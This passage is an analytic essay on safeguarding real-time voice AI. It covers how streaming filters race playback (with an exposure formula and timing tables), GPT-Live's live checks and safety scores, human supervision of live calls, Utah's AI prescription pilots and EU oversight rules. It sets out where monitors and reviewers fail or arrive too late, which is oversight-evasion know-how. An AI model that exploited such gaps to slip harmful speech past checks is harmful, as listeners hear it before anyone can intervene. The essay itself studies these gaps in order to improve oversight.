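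Buffering adds delay. Microsoft estimates that its filters add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run, such as on the user's input or the model's output. A buffered filter must also wait for a chunk to fill. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* sets a default interval of 50 characters between checks, and a longer interval produces larger chunks and fewer checks.

Suppose a text model writes 75 characters a second, and a filter takes 100 milliseconds to check each 50-character chunk. A voice reading the output could start after about 0.8 seconds. It would take 3.3 seconds to say the first chunk, leaving plenty of time to write and check the next. In a cascaded voice system with a fast text model, buffering therefore adds only a fairly short wait at the start.

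### Speech that exists before anyone hears it

Turn-based speech models can also work ahead of the listener. The server generates audio "faster than realtime", according to *Realtime*, OpenAI's guide to its programming interface for live speech. The device plays the audio at normal speed, so unheard speech builds up. The playback lead is how far the generated speech is ahead of what the listener has heard. A filter can use that time to check words before the listener hears them.

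OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers, releases audio at once and runs the developer's filters on the transcript of the model's speech, according to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*. By default, the filters run after every 100 characters and again on the final transcript. Producing the transcript usually takes less time than speaking it, so a filter can "often" cut off unsafe speech before the user hears it. The developer can choose a longer interval, such as 500 characters, or check only the finished transcript.

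How often the filter wins depends on a few numbers. Suppose a voice speaks at 15 characters a second and the system checks its transcript every 100 characters. Each verdict takes half a second, and playback starts at the same moment as generation. Leaving out network delays, the gap between the listener hearing a harmful phrase and the filter's verdict on it is

Exposure = c/g + d − p/s

Here p is the character where the harmful phrase ends, and c is the character where the next check runs. The model generates g characters a second, the voice speaks s characters a second, and the filter takes d seconds to return a verdict. If the result is negative, the verdict comes before the listener hears the phrase.

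For a phrase that ends at character 150, the next check runs at character 200. A model that generates five times as fast as speech reaches character 200 after 2.7 seconds, and the verdict comes at 3.2 seconds. The listener wouldn't hear the phrase until 10 seconds in. If the model generates only as fast as the voice speaks, it takes 13.3 seconds to reach the check. The table gives the results for this phrase and for one at character 20:

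| Harmful phrase ends at | Speed of generation | Listener would hear it at | Verdict comes at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character 150 | Five times speech | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | Stopped 6.8 s before it is heard |
| Character 150 | Same as speech | 10.0 s | 13.8 s | Stopped 3.8 s too late |
| Character 20 | Five times speech | 1.3 s | 1.8 s | Stopped 0.5 s too late |
| Character 20 | Same as speech | 1.3 s | 7.2 s | Stopped 5.8 s too late |

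In the second row, the voice says about ten words after the harmful phrase before the filter stops it. If those words are the rest of a set of instructions, the listener hears them too.

The fast system fails only at the start of the answer, before its text is far enough ahead of the speech. The listener hears anything that ends within the first 27 characters, or about five words, such as "Yes, that's safe", which has 16. The filter would stop a phrase at character 150 in time even if the model generated only 1.4 times as fast as speech, rather than five times.

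For a model that generates at the pace of speech, checking more often reduces the delay more than judging faster. Cutting the verdict time from half a second to a tenth reduces the delay on the phrase at character 150 from 3.8 to 3.4 seconds. Checking every 20 characters with the half-second verdict reduces it to 1.2 seconds, but more frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. Even checking after every character couldn't bring the delay below the verdict time unless the filter could predict the harmful phrase before it was complete, as forecasting filters such as StreamGuard try to do.

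A large playback lead also gives a filter time to read a whole answer while the user is still listening. A 600-character answer takes 40 seconds to say, but a model generating text at five times the speed of speech finishes it in 8. A filter that takes half a second to reach a verdict could then judge the complete text when the listener had heard about a fifth of it. If an answer about two medicines lacked a warning, a filter with enough medical knowledge could notice and have the voice add one before the person hung up. If the model generated text only at the pace of speech, the same verdict would come half a second after the last word.

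### Stopping the voice as well as the model

A playback lead can make it harder to stop speech quickly. In the worked example, the verdict on the harmful phrase at character 150 comes after 3.2 seconds. By then the fast model has generated nearly 16 seconds of speech, and almost 13 seconds of it, including the phrase, are still waiting to play. If the filter stops the model but doesn't clear the queue, the listener will still hear the phrase.

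Audio can be queued in more than one place. Pydantic's *Turns and interruptions*, a guide to a toolkit for building AI agents, describes a connection in which a web browser exchanges audio with the speech provider while the developer's own server supervises. After the model stops, the provider keeps sending audio it has already produced, so the developer has to clear that outgoing audio. The application must separately clear the browser's own queue.

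OpenAI's Agents SDK clears queued speech itself when the connection uses WebRTC, a standard for live audio in browsers. With WebSocket, a more general kind of connection, the developer has to stop the playback. A developer who tests a filter by reading the transcript could see the answer stop at the right word and not notice that the audio kept playing.

### Models that speak as they generate

A full-duplex model has less reason to generate speech ahead of playback, because it adjusts what it says to what it hears. If it had prepared ten seconds of speech and the user said "Wait", much of that speech would be useless. If Thinking Machines' model plays each of its 200-millisecond slices as soon as it is ready, it can't be much more than 200 milliseconds ahead of what the listener hears.

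OpenAI hasn't published GPT-Live's playback lead. Uberti and Malkani write that their system has to deliver every frame of audio on schedule, and that they kept buffering to a minimum throughout. Both suggest that the lead is short. A filter that depends on a long lead would therefore work less well with GPT-Live than with a turn-based model. GPT-Live would be closer to the table rows in which generation runs at the speed of speech, though its checks may run more often than every 100 characters or take less than half a second.

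Buffering also causes a longer delay here. A model that generates at the pace of speech needs 3.3 seconds to fill a 50-character chunk. If the filter then took 100 milliseconds to check it, every remark would reach the user about 3.4 seconds late, whereas the faster text model made the user wait 0.8 seconds once. A full-duplex model with that delay has lost most of its advantage. A shorter buffer would reduce the delay but give the filter less text to check.

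Delegation can restore some of the lead. When GPT-Live passes a hard question to a stronger model, that model can finish its answer in text before the voice model starts to speak it. In OpenAI's code sample connecting GPT-Live-1 to Codex, the application waits for Codex's complete reply before sending it to the voice model, so a developer could put an ordinary whole-answer filter between those two steps. The filter would not cover what the voice model said to the user while waiting, or any mistake it made in retelling the answer.

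Developers can also run a filter alongside the speech. OpenAI lets a developer's server attach to a GPT-Live session in progress, receive the transcripts of both speakers piece by piece, and send commands. A company can use this to apply its own rules, such as forbidding a booking assistant from promising a refund. The filter has to wait for the transcript, and its command then has to reach the session, so the playback lead would have to cover both delays.

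### What a transcript leaves out

A speech-to-speech model can pick up tone and inflection that a filter reading the transcript can't. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* lists this extra information as an advantage of processing speech without a text step. If a user says "I'm fine" while crying, the model may respond to the crying, but the filter receives only the words "I'm fine". The transcript also leaves out the model's own tone, which can make "Go on, then" an invitation or a dare.

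Some safeguards check the audio itself, so they don't have to wait for text. In 2024 OpenAI ran a classifier on GPT-4o's speech as the model produced it, and blocked the output if the voice no longer matched the preset one. This protected against imitations of real people, which a transcript wouldn't reveal. However, recognising a voice is a much narrower task than recognising harmful advice.

In OpenAI's Realtime interface, a separate speech-recognition model transcribes the user's speech while the voice model prepares a reply, so the transcript can arrive after the reply has started. OpenAI calls the transcript a "rough guide" and warns that it may differ from how the voice model interpreted the speech. For example, if a user asks about hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, the recognition model might write hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug. Even if the voice model recognized the name correctly,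 the filter would compare its answer with a question about the wrong drug.

Late transcripts particularly affect filters that check the request and the answer together, as Anthropic's do to catch disguised answers. In a voice conversation, the filter may have to assess the start of an answer before it has the transcript of the request, which it needs to interpret that answer. With a turn-based model, a developer can switch off automatic replies and check the request first, but then the user has to wait.

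Interruptions leave gaps in the record of what the model said. When a user interrupts, the application can report to OpenAI's server how much of the audio it played, and the server deletes the rest. The server also deletes the text transcript, so that the conversation history doesn't include words the user never heard. Interrupted answers therefore have no final transcript, as OpenAI notes in its guide to the Agents SDK. A filter that runs only on final transcripts may never check an interrupted answer. A reviewer may also have trouble finding out exactly what the model said just before someone objected.

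GPT-Live's transcripts involve more guesswork because its servers have to reconstruct turns from overlapping speech. Uberti and Malkani say that ChatGPT's display uses the provisional transcript, while logging for analytics requires the final one. They don't specify which version the safety tools use. A tool that used the provisional version would have a shorter exposure window but might attribute a sentence to the wrong speaker.

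Reconstruction can also remove information that matters for safety. The servers keep the assistant's displayed answers coherent even when the user speaks in the middle of them, so a reader may not be able to tell which words the user was responding to. Leaving out the assistant's brief acknowledgements is usually harmless, but a warm "yeah" could sound like approval to a user describing a plan to stop taking their medication, and a tool that checks only messages might miss it.

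### GPT-Live's live checks and test results

GPT-Live's system card describes checks on both sides of the conversation. OpenAI writes that the system examines the user's input and the model's generated output "as the conversation unfolds". If it detects potentially unsafe content, it can:

- steer the response in a safer direction
- interrupt the response
- play a spoken safety message
- show support resources as text
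- end the voice conversation, in higher-risk cases

For biological and chemical risks, automated monitors can interrupt and end a call, and OpenAI can degrade the service for people who repeatedly abuse it. When GPT-Live delegates a question, the stronger model's safeguards also apply. In conversations about self-harm, the system can offer crisis helplines. If the risk is higher and a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent.

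None of these measures can remove words the user has already heard. A safety message can correct or counteract them, which makes it more useful than silence when someone has just heard bad advice. Ending the call limits further harm but also prevents any correction by voice. Doing so could be a particularly bad response to a false alarm, for instance if the call suddenly cut off while someone in distress was talking about a friend's suicide.

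The system card also reports how safely the models themselves answered difficult prompts. One set came from recordings of real conversations that users had agreed to share. For the other, OpenAI wrote prompts based on its safety policies and turned them into speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), the system it replaced. Scores go up to 1, and higher is better:

| Category | AVM, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | AVM, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
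|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | not reported | not reported | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not reported | not reported | 0.61 | 0.97 |

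On the real prompts, GPT-Live-1 improved most on illicit behaviour. On the synthetic prompts, it did better than AVM in every category, with the largest gain on gore. These improvements matter more for speech than for buffered text, because if the model refuses a harmful request from its first word, the listener hears nothing harmful, however slow the filter is. A live check then has to deal only with the cases in which the model's training fails.

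But the results probably exaggerate the improvement over AVM. OpenAI built the real-prompt set around cases in which AVM was not yet responding ideally, and aimed the synthetic prompts at areas where it expected its existing models to do worst. A new model will tend to look better on questions chosen because the old one did poorly on them. For the same reason, the scores don't measure how often either system gives an unsafe answer in ordinary use, as OpenAI points out.

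The results are least reassuring for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the AI. GPT-Live-1's score rose on synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on real ones. OpenAI calls the fall slight and not statistically significant. If the scores are shares of acceptable answers, a fall this large would normally be significant with about 270 or more prompts, so the category probably had fewer. GPT-Live-1 mini, the smaller model that free users get, scored 0.78 on the real prompts, the same as its predecessor. The real prompts often included longer histories and persistent attempts to steer the model, and OpenAI cautions that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real use.

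OpenAI writes that in the real-prompt test it transcribed the recordings, generated the model's response and then evaluated that response. It is also unclear from this description whether the model received the audio or the transcript. The synthetic test did use spoken input.

Neither test measures the live checks. The system card doesn't report how long they take to intervene, how often they miss harm or how often they raise false alarms. Red teamers, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, also tested the models without system-level protections to see how well the safety training held up by itself. They tried methods including voices that sounded like children's, impersonation and altered audio. Because those protections were absent, their work can't show how quickly a live check would have stopped anything they found.

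The most useful missing figure would be the time to intervention. OpenAI could measure it from the end of a harmful phrase until the user's device falls silent, including the time needed to clear queued audio. An average could hide long delays, so the slowest few percent of interventions would matter too.

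## What can a human reviewer still do during a live conversation?

In the GPT-Live system card, OpenAI describes software that can automatically steer, interrupt or end a call, but no person who listens during the call. A company that wanted people involved could have them approve speech before the user hears it, watch calls and step in, or check the records afterwards. The pace of conversation makes approval impossible in practice and stepping in difficult, but it hardly affects later checks.

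### Approving every sentence

A sentence of 75 characters takes about five seconds to say. If a reviewer needs three seconds to read it and two to decide whether it is safe, the listener would wait five seconds in silence before every five-second sentence, and a one-minute answer would take two minutes. In the virtual-reality experiment by Maslych and colleagues, people found delays beyond four seconds the hardest to tolerate, and those delays came only once per reply.

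Even choosing between two prepared replies takes people longer than the typical gap between speakers, so quicker reviewers wouldn't solve the problem. A full-duplex model would also have to hold each sentence for review, and the user might have said something else by the time the reviewer released it.

The staffing would also be impractical. A service that handles a million ten-minute calls a day has about 6,900 in progress at any moment. Each call would need its own reviewer, because assistants on different calls may be talking at the same time. Keeping one post filled day and night takes nearly five people on 35-hour weeks, so the service would have to employ about 33,000 reviewers, roughly as many people as it would need to answer the calls without AI.

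### Reviewing only the flagged calls

Suppose a company handles a million calls a day, software flags 1% of them, and a person spends three minutes on each flag. That makes 10,000 flags and 30,000 minutes of work a day. A day has 1,440 minutes, so about 21 reviewers must be working at all times. This takes a staff of about 100, which a company with that many calls can afford.

With exactly 21 reviewers, however, flags would pile up whenever several came in together. The table shows the average wait before a review begins, if flags arrive at random and the length of a review varies randomly around three minutes:

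| Reviewers on duty | Share of time they are busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 99% | 17 minutes |
| 22 | 95% | 1.9 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 12 seconds |

Adding four reviewers cuts the wait from longer than the call to a few seconds. A real service would need more reviewers at busy hours, because calls don't arrive evenly over the day.

The review itself still takes three minutes, long enough for an assistant talking continuously to say more than 450 words. If flags are equally likely at any point in a ten-minute call, about 30% of reviews would end after the caller had hung up, even if every review started immediately. Someone who asks about two medicines and hears "Yes, that's safe" may hang up within seconds. The reviewer could then only call back, and only if the service has the caller's number and permission to use it.

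A review helps the caller more while they are still on the line, because the reviewer can have the assistant correct itself or can join the call. A company could also ask the reviewer for a quick decision first, such as whether to pause the call, and leave the full review for later. The reviewer would then step in sooner but have less time to understand what had happened.

### Listening in

Call centres have long supervised live calls. Their telephone systems commonly let a supervisor listen silently, speak to the agent without the customer hearing, or join the call. All three could work with an AI agent. Developers can attach a server to a GPT-Live session and send commands to the session, so a supervisor's private advice could reach the model as a written instruction.

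A reviewer who watches and can intervene, but whose approval the system doesn't need, is said to be on the loop. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) gives Salesforce's customer-service software as an example. Supervisors see live transcripts of AI agents' conversations, with flags for the customer's mood, and can transfer a conversation to a human agent. According to the paper, the software doesn't escalate conversations automatically, so a supervisor has to notice the problem.

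Moderators of voice chat in games often work from recordings instead of listening live. Since 2023, Microsoft's Xbox consoles have let a player save a 60-second clip of an incident and send it to moderators, who can replay it. This suits abuse, which the victim notices, but it wouldn't bring in many reports of wrong medical advice, because a listener who believes the advice has no reason to report it.

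### What people miss when they watch machines

Watching for rare events is tiring, and people get worse at it quickly. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report every double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. In the staffing example, each reviewer would check 20 flags an hour, so if only one flag in 20 were right, they would see one real problem an hour.

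Software that points out problems can help, but people come to rely on it too much (automation bias). In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to events on their instruments. Some had a computer aid that alerted them to most of these events. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. A supervisor who waits for flags is likely to miss much of what the software misses, including the omitted warnings that streaming filters can't detect.

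Someone who does step in needs time to understand the situation. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency, which took them between about 2 and 26 seconds. The drivers could see the road ahead, whereas a supervisor joining a call has to find out what the caller wanted and what the assistant has already told them. Dials and cars are too different from conversation for these numbers to apply to call supervisors, but the same difficulties appeared when Alibaba had people supervise AI agents in customer service.

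### Taking over from an AI agent at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 text chats on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard problems, while they continued to handle other chats themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the agent. The researchers call this arrangement human in the loop, but the supervisors were on the loop, because the agent sent its messages without anyone's approval.

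The supervisors could take over a chat whenever they chose. Since they couldn't watch everything, monitoring software also handed them chats when a problem was beyond the agent or the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. In chats of the kind the agent could handle, the supervised group was 16.8% faster, but customers rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within a week.

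The researchers then looked at 11,069 chats that the agent had started, and matched each one with a similar chat that a person had handled alone. This table shows how the agent's chats differed from the matched ones:

| What happened | Chats | Length | Customers who came back within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody took over | 3,874 | 65% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |
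| A worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | 10% longer | 3 points fewer, but the evidence is weak | 0.52 lower |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent | 4,879 | 19% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Software flagged frustration | 954 | 41% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |

Human supervisors took control of 65% of these chats, so the agent was much weaker than one a company would deploy in 2026. In about a fifth of the takeovers, the supervisor acted before the software did. Supervisors could rescue a chat when the agent had only met a problem it couldn't solve, though this took some extra time, but they mostly failed once the software had detected frustration.

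This was partly because workers who took over the frustrated chats replied more slowly, sent fewer messages, and did less to gather information or offer solutions, although they showed about as much empathy as in other takeovers. The software tended to flag frustration late in the chat. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these customers as lost causes and made less effort, and conclude that supervisors should step in early.

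That advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Alibaba randomised which workers had the agent, not when those workers took over from it. The matching used 12 characteristics of the chats, customers and workers, and none can fully capture how difficult a chat was going to be. Workers may also have chosen to step into chats they thought they could save. The customers who became frustrated might have been hard to satisfy at any point.

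Taking over a spoken conversation is harder than taking over a text chat. The workers had about three chats open at once, and the average wait for a reply across all chats was nearly 15 seconds. A worker who takes over a text chat can use that time to read the earlier messages. On the phone, 15 seconds of silence would be alarming unless the assistant said it was transferring the call. The new person would also have to rely on a transcript that may be late or wrong, or ask the caller to explain everything again.

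Companies also have to decide whether supervising the AI should be a separate job. Wang and colleagues suggest that specialists might notice trouble sooner and respond more willingly. But they would deal all day with customers whom the AI had already annoyed, and might lose touch with the ordinary work. Workers who did both jobs gave more attention to the chats they handled themselves because the AI took some of their load, and their ratings on those chats rose by 0.09 points.

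### Nolla Health's prescriptions in Utah

Companies may postpone review even when nobody needs a reply within a second. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes topical acne treatments. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and a treatment plan is ready in 10 to 15 minutes. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can select only from treatment pathways that people approved beforehand. The pilot excludes severe acne and oral medicines.

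Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes Nolla's own post, gives a somewhat different schedule from ASCO AI in Oncology:

| Patients | Review according to ABC News | Review according to ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | A physician approves every prescription first |
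| Up to 500 | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician checks afterwards, every day |
| Later patients | A physician checks a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | A physician checks a sample every week |

In both accounts, physicians first approve each prescription, then check all of them later, and finally check only some. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, Nolla needs the state's written approval, 95% agreement between its system and the physicians, and no serious adverse events.

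These conditions are reasonable for acne cream but would be weak for a riskier drug. A treatment that seriously harmed 3% of patients would still have about a 5% chance of harming none of the first 100. The agreement figure may also overstate the system's accuracy, because physicians who see a prescription before they judge it may tend to accept it. Having them choose a treatment before comparing it with the system's choice would be a better test, though it would take longer.

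A 10% sample protects the programme more than the individual patient. If the system made the same mistake with ten patients in a month, the sample would include at least one of them about 65% of the time. A physician would never look at most of the ten cases unless the patients reported a problem. Patients can, however, message a physician through the app at any time, according to ABC News.

Utah can delay a company's move through the stages. An earlier pilot lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot pending further discussion. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports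 that the pilot was still in its first phase by November, with a practitioner authorising every request.

Utah is now considering a stricter definition of review. On November 24 its AI office published draft legislation, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises. In a "meaningful review", a licensed provider evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient gets it, and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft names five practices that don't count:

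- reviewing some outputs and not others
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it
- making sure only that the software worked or that the paperwork has no gaps
- letting outputs through by default, so that the clinician can only block them
- overloading the clinician, or leaving them without the time or information to judge each output

Nolla's second and third stages would fail this test, and so would any supervision of live speech that lets the assistant talk without approval. A voice assistant that diagnosed patients over the phone would therefore probably count as autonomous, however many clinicians were listening. The draft would allow it only under a temporary agreement with the state, like those Nolla and Doctronic have, which puts the company under regular audit.

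### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

European law asks for something less demanding than Utah's proposed test. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the AI Act's rules on human oversight. Companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In proportion to the risk, the people assigned to the job must be able to:

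- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Nobody has to approve each output unless a high-risk system is identifying people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data. In that case, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is considered disproportionate.

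Supervisors with live transcripts, good training and the power to end calls might therefore satisfy Article 14 while failing Utah's proposed test. The power to override is also less useful in speech, because a supervisor can override a recommendation to reject a job applicant before anyone acts on it, but not a sentence the applicant has already heard.

Most voice assistants aren't high-risk systems under the Act, because the classification depends on what a system is for, not whether it talks. One high-risk group consists of systems with listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. It would normally include a voice agent that interviewed and scored job applicants, or one that sorted emergency calls by urgency. The other group consists of AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as some medical devices. A general assistant that someone happens to ask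 about two medicines would usually be outside both groups.

The duties aren't in force yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The requirement to stay aware of automation bias may be the hardest to meet. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for the bias between AI providers and the organisations that deploy their systems. The provider has to make awareness possible, but it usually can't control how many calls a deployer's supervisor must watch or how long the shift is. Knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it either, and a trained supervisor can still miss a call that the software failed to flag.

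### Who gets the blame

Critics of human oversight worry that it mainly gives companies somebody to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a related complaint that many people treat oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once a person is overseeing it.

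Experiments with mock jurors give this worry some support. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did. Telling the jurors that half of the AI's flags were false alarms lowered that figure to 48.8%.

A reviewer who clears a flagged call that turns out to be harmful is in much the same position as that radiologist. The company's records would show that the software flagged the call and the reviewer dismissed the flag. They might not show that it was the reviewer's 150th flag of the shift, or that nearly all the earlier ones had been false. The false alarm rate was what helped the radiologist most, and reviewers won't have it if their company doesn't record it.

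In a second study, about 75% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Reviewers of recorded calls could likewise listen before seeing what the software flagged, but someone supervising a live call seldom has time to do so.

The law can also put responsibility on the companies. Utah's draft presumes that a clinician who acted on a wrong output met the standard of care if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error, but this presumption doesn't protect the hospital or the developer. If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, patients could sue whoever controls the system for malpractice, including the developer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026)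 already makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service.

Oversight is more than a way to assign blame if reviewers can change the system. Suppose the assistant in the staffing example wrongly approves the same two medicines in 100 of its million daily calls. Reviewers who read the transcripts of a random 1% of calls have a 63% chance of catching the mistake on the first day and a 95% chance within three days, if they know enough to recognise it. At three minutes a transcript, this takes another 21 people on duty. About 300 callers would have heard the wrong answer by the end of the third day.

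None of those callers benefits from the audit directly, but once a reviewer finds one bad call, they can find the others by searching the stored transcripts for the two drug names. The company can then contact the people who asked about them. It can also protect the next day's callers by stopping the assistant from answering questions about that pair until someone has fixed the error. This requires the company to keep usable records and give reviewers the authority to switch off part of a service that is making money.

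## Do users judge worse when they must listen and answer at once?

Someone who asks aloud about two medicines instead of in writing has less time to think before the conversation moves on, and has nothing to reread. These losses can occur separately, since a written answer can come with a deadline and people can replay a voicemail.

Researchers have studied how deadlines affect judgment much more than how speech does. Nobody seems to have measured how often people catch the mistakes of a voice AI that answers within a second. The evidence comes mostly from written tasks that took seconds or minutes, so it can only suggest how well people might judge in a faster, spoken exchange.

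### Taking advice against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) tested how a deadline affects people who have an AI adviser. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they used a sick alien's symptoms and a set of rules to work out the best medicine for it. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a weaker but acceptable one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. The researchers defined overreliance as the share of these poor recommendations that a participant followed.

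In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on the puzzles for 20 minutes. Some of them saw timers, including one that recommended a limit for each puzzle:

| When the advice appeared | Timers | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 86 | 66% | – |
| Never | Yes | 44 | 51% | – |
| With the puzzle | No | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 41 | 74% | 59% |
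| After the person's own answer | No | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| After the person's own answer | Yes | 55 | 76% | 44% |

People who saw the advice along with the puzzle followed many more poor recommendations when they were in a hurry. Their accuracy barely fell, because the AI was right more often than not. Hurried people also did far better with the advice than without it, so relying on the AI was a reasonable way to save time.

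The harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. Here 40% of its recommendations were poor, so an 18-point rise in overreliance means people accepted about seven more poor recommendations per hundred puzzles. If the AI were wrong 2% of the time, the same rise would mean about four more per thousand.

The effect was unclear in the other experiment, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance rose only from 51% to 56%, which could easily be chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people kept hurrying when a timed block was followed by an untimed one, which could plausibly have hidden the effect. But the groups with AI advice in the larger experiment had only about 45 people each, so someone should repeat it before anyone relies on the 18-point figure.

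Time pressure can also make people follow an AI less. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which people gave their own answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance on the AI. People in a hurry may stick with whichever answer they have first, which would explain both results. In a voice conversation, the first answer is usually the assistant's, because people tend to ask about things they haven't worked out for themselves.

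*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports slightly higher average reliance on an AI under time pressure among people who assessed pathology images with its help. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with the AI) to 1 (complete agreement), the average was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. These are simple averages of 280 judgements each, and the difference may be due to chance. The participants' confidence hardly changed, so they may not have noticed any difference in how they worked.

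### Judging headlines in seven seconds

People are better at rejecting false claims when they have time to think. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) asked about a thousand people whether political headlines from social media were accurate. Half of the headlines were false. About 600 participants judged each headline twice. The first time, they had seven seconds and also had to remember a pattern of five dots. The second time, they had no time limit and no dots to remember. The other 400 or so judged each headline once, with no time limit.

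With time to think, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The published regression suggests that the odds of believing a false headline fell by about a third, so if 30% of people believed one at first, about 23% would believe it after thinking. This happened whether or not the headline suited the reader's politics. More thought didn't make people more partisan, which is evidence against some psychologists' argument that people use reasoning mainly to defend their own side.

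A hurried first answer sometimes had a lasting effect. In a separate test, 623 people judged headlines with no political slant. Even after time to reconsider, those who had first answered in a hurry were slightly worse at telling true headlines from false ones than those who had not been rushed. The same happened in the main experiment with headlines that went against the reader's politics. A user who has already said "OK, great" to a voice assistant might similarly find it harder to change their mind after the call, though judging headlines is very different from having a conversation.

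The experiment can't separate the effect of the seven-second limit from the effect of having to remember the dots. Listeners also have something to remember, the answer itself, so speech might make people more credulous even when they have plenty of time.

### When thinking longer doesn't help

First impressions are often right. Rushing did little harm to people's judgement of true headlines, except that hurried participants believed fewer of those that went against their politics. Psychologists have also used the two-answer method on reasoning problems, and growing evidence suggests that many people who end up with the right answer had it from the start. Careful thinkers may do well partly because they are better educated, in which case telling other people to slow down would help less than expected.

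Someone who knows nothing about two medicines can't choose better between them by thinking for another minute. They would need to use the time to read a leaflet or call someone.

People also have to use the time well, and some designs force them to. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several, such as having people make their own decision before they see the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation beside the recommendation did. But people liked and trusted them less, and they mostly helped those who enjoy thinking hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

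In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision on a civic question. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could use a chatbot throughout, only in the first third of that time, only in the last third, or not at all.

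With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, those who began alone wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents. The extra 20 minutes helped the people who started with the chatbot very little. The groups rated their own critical thinking about the same, so people probably can't tell whether the AI is helping them think.

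This result weakens the case for simply making voice assistants slower. A quick answer may help a user in a hurry decide better than they would unaided, but users with plenty of time may waste it if the assistant answers before they have thought for themselves.

### How a delay changes the way an answer seems

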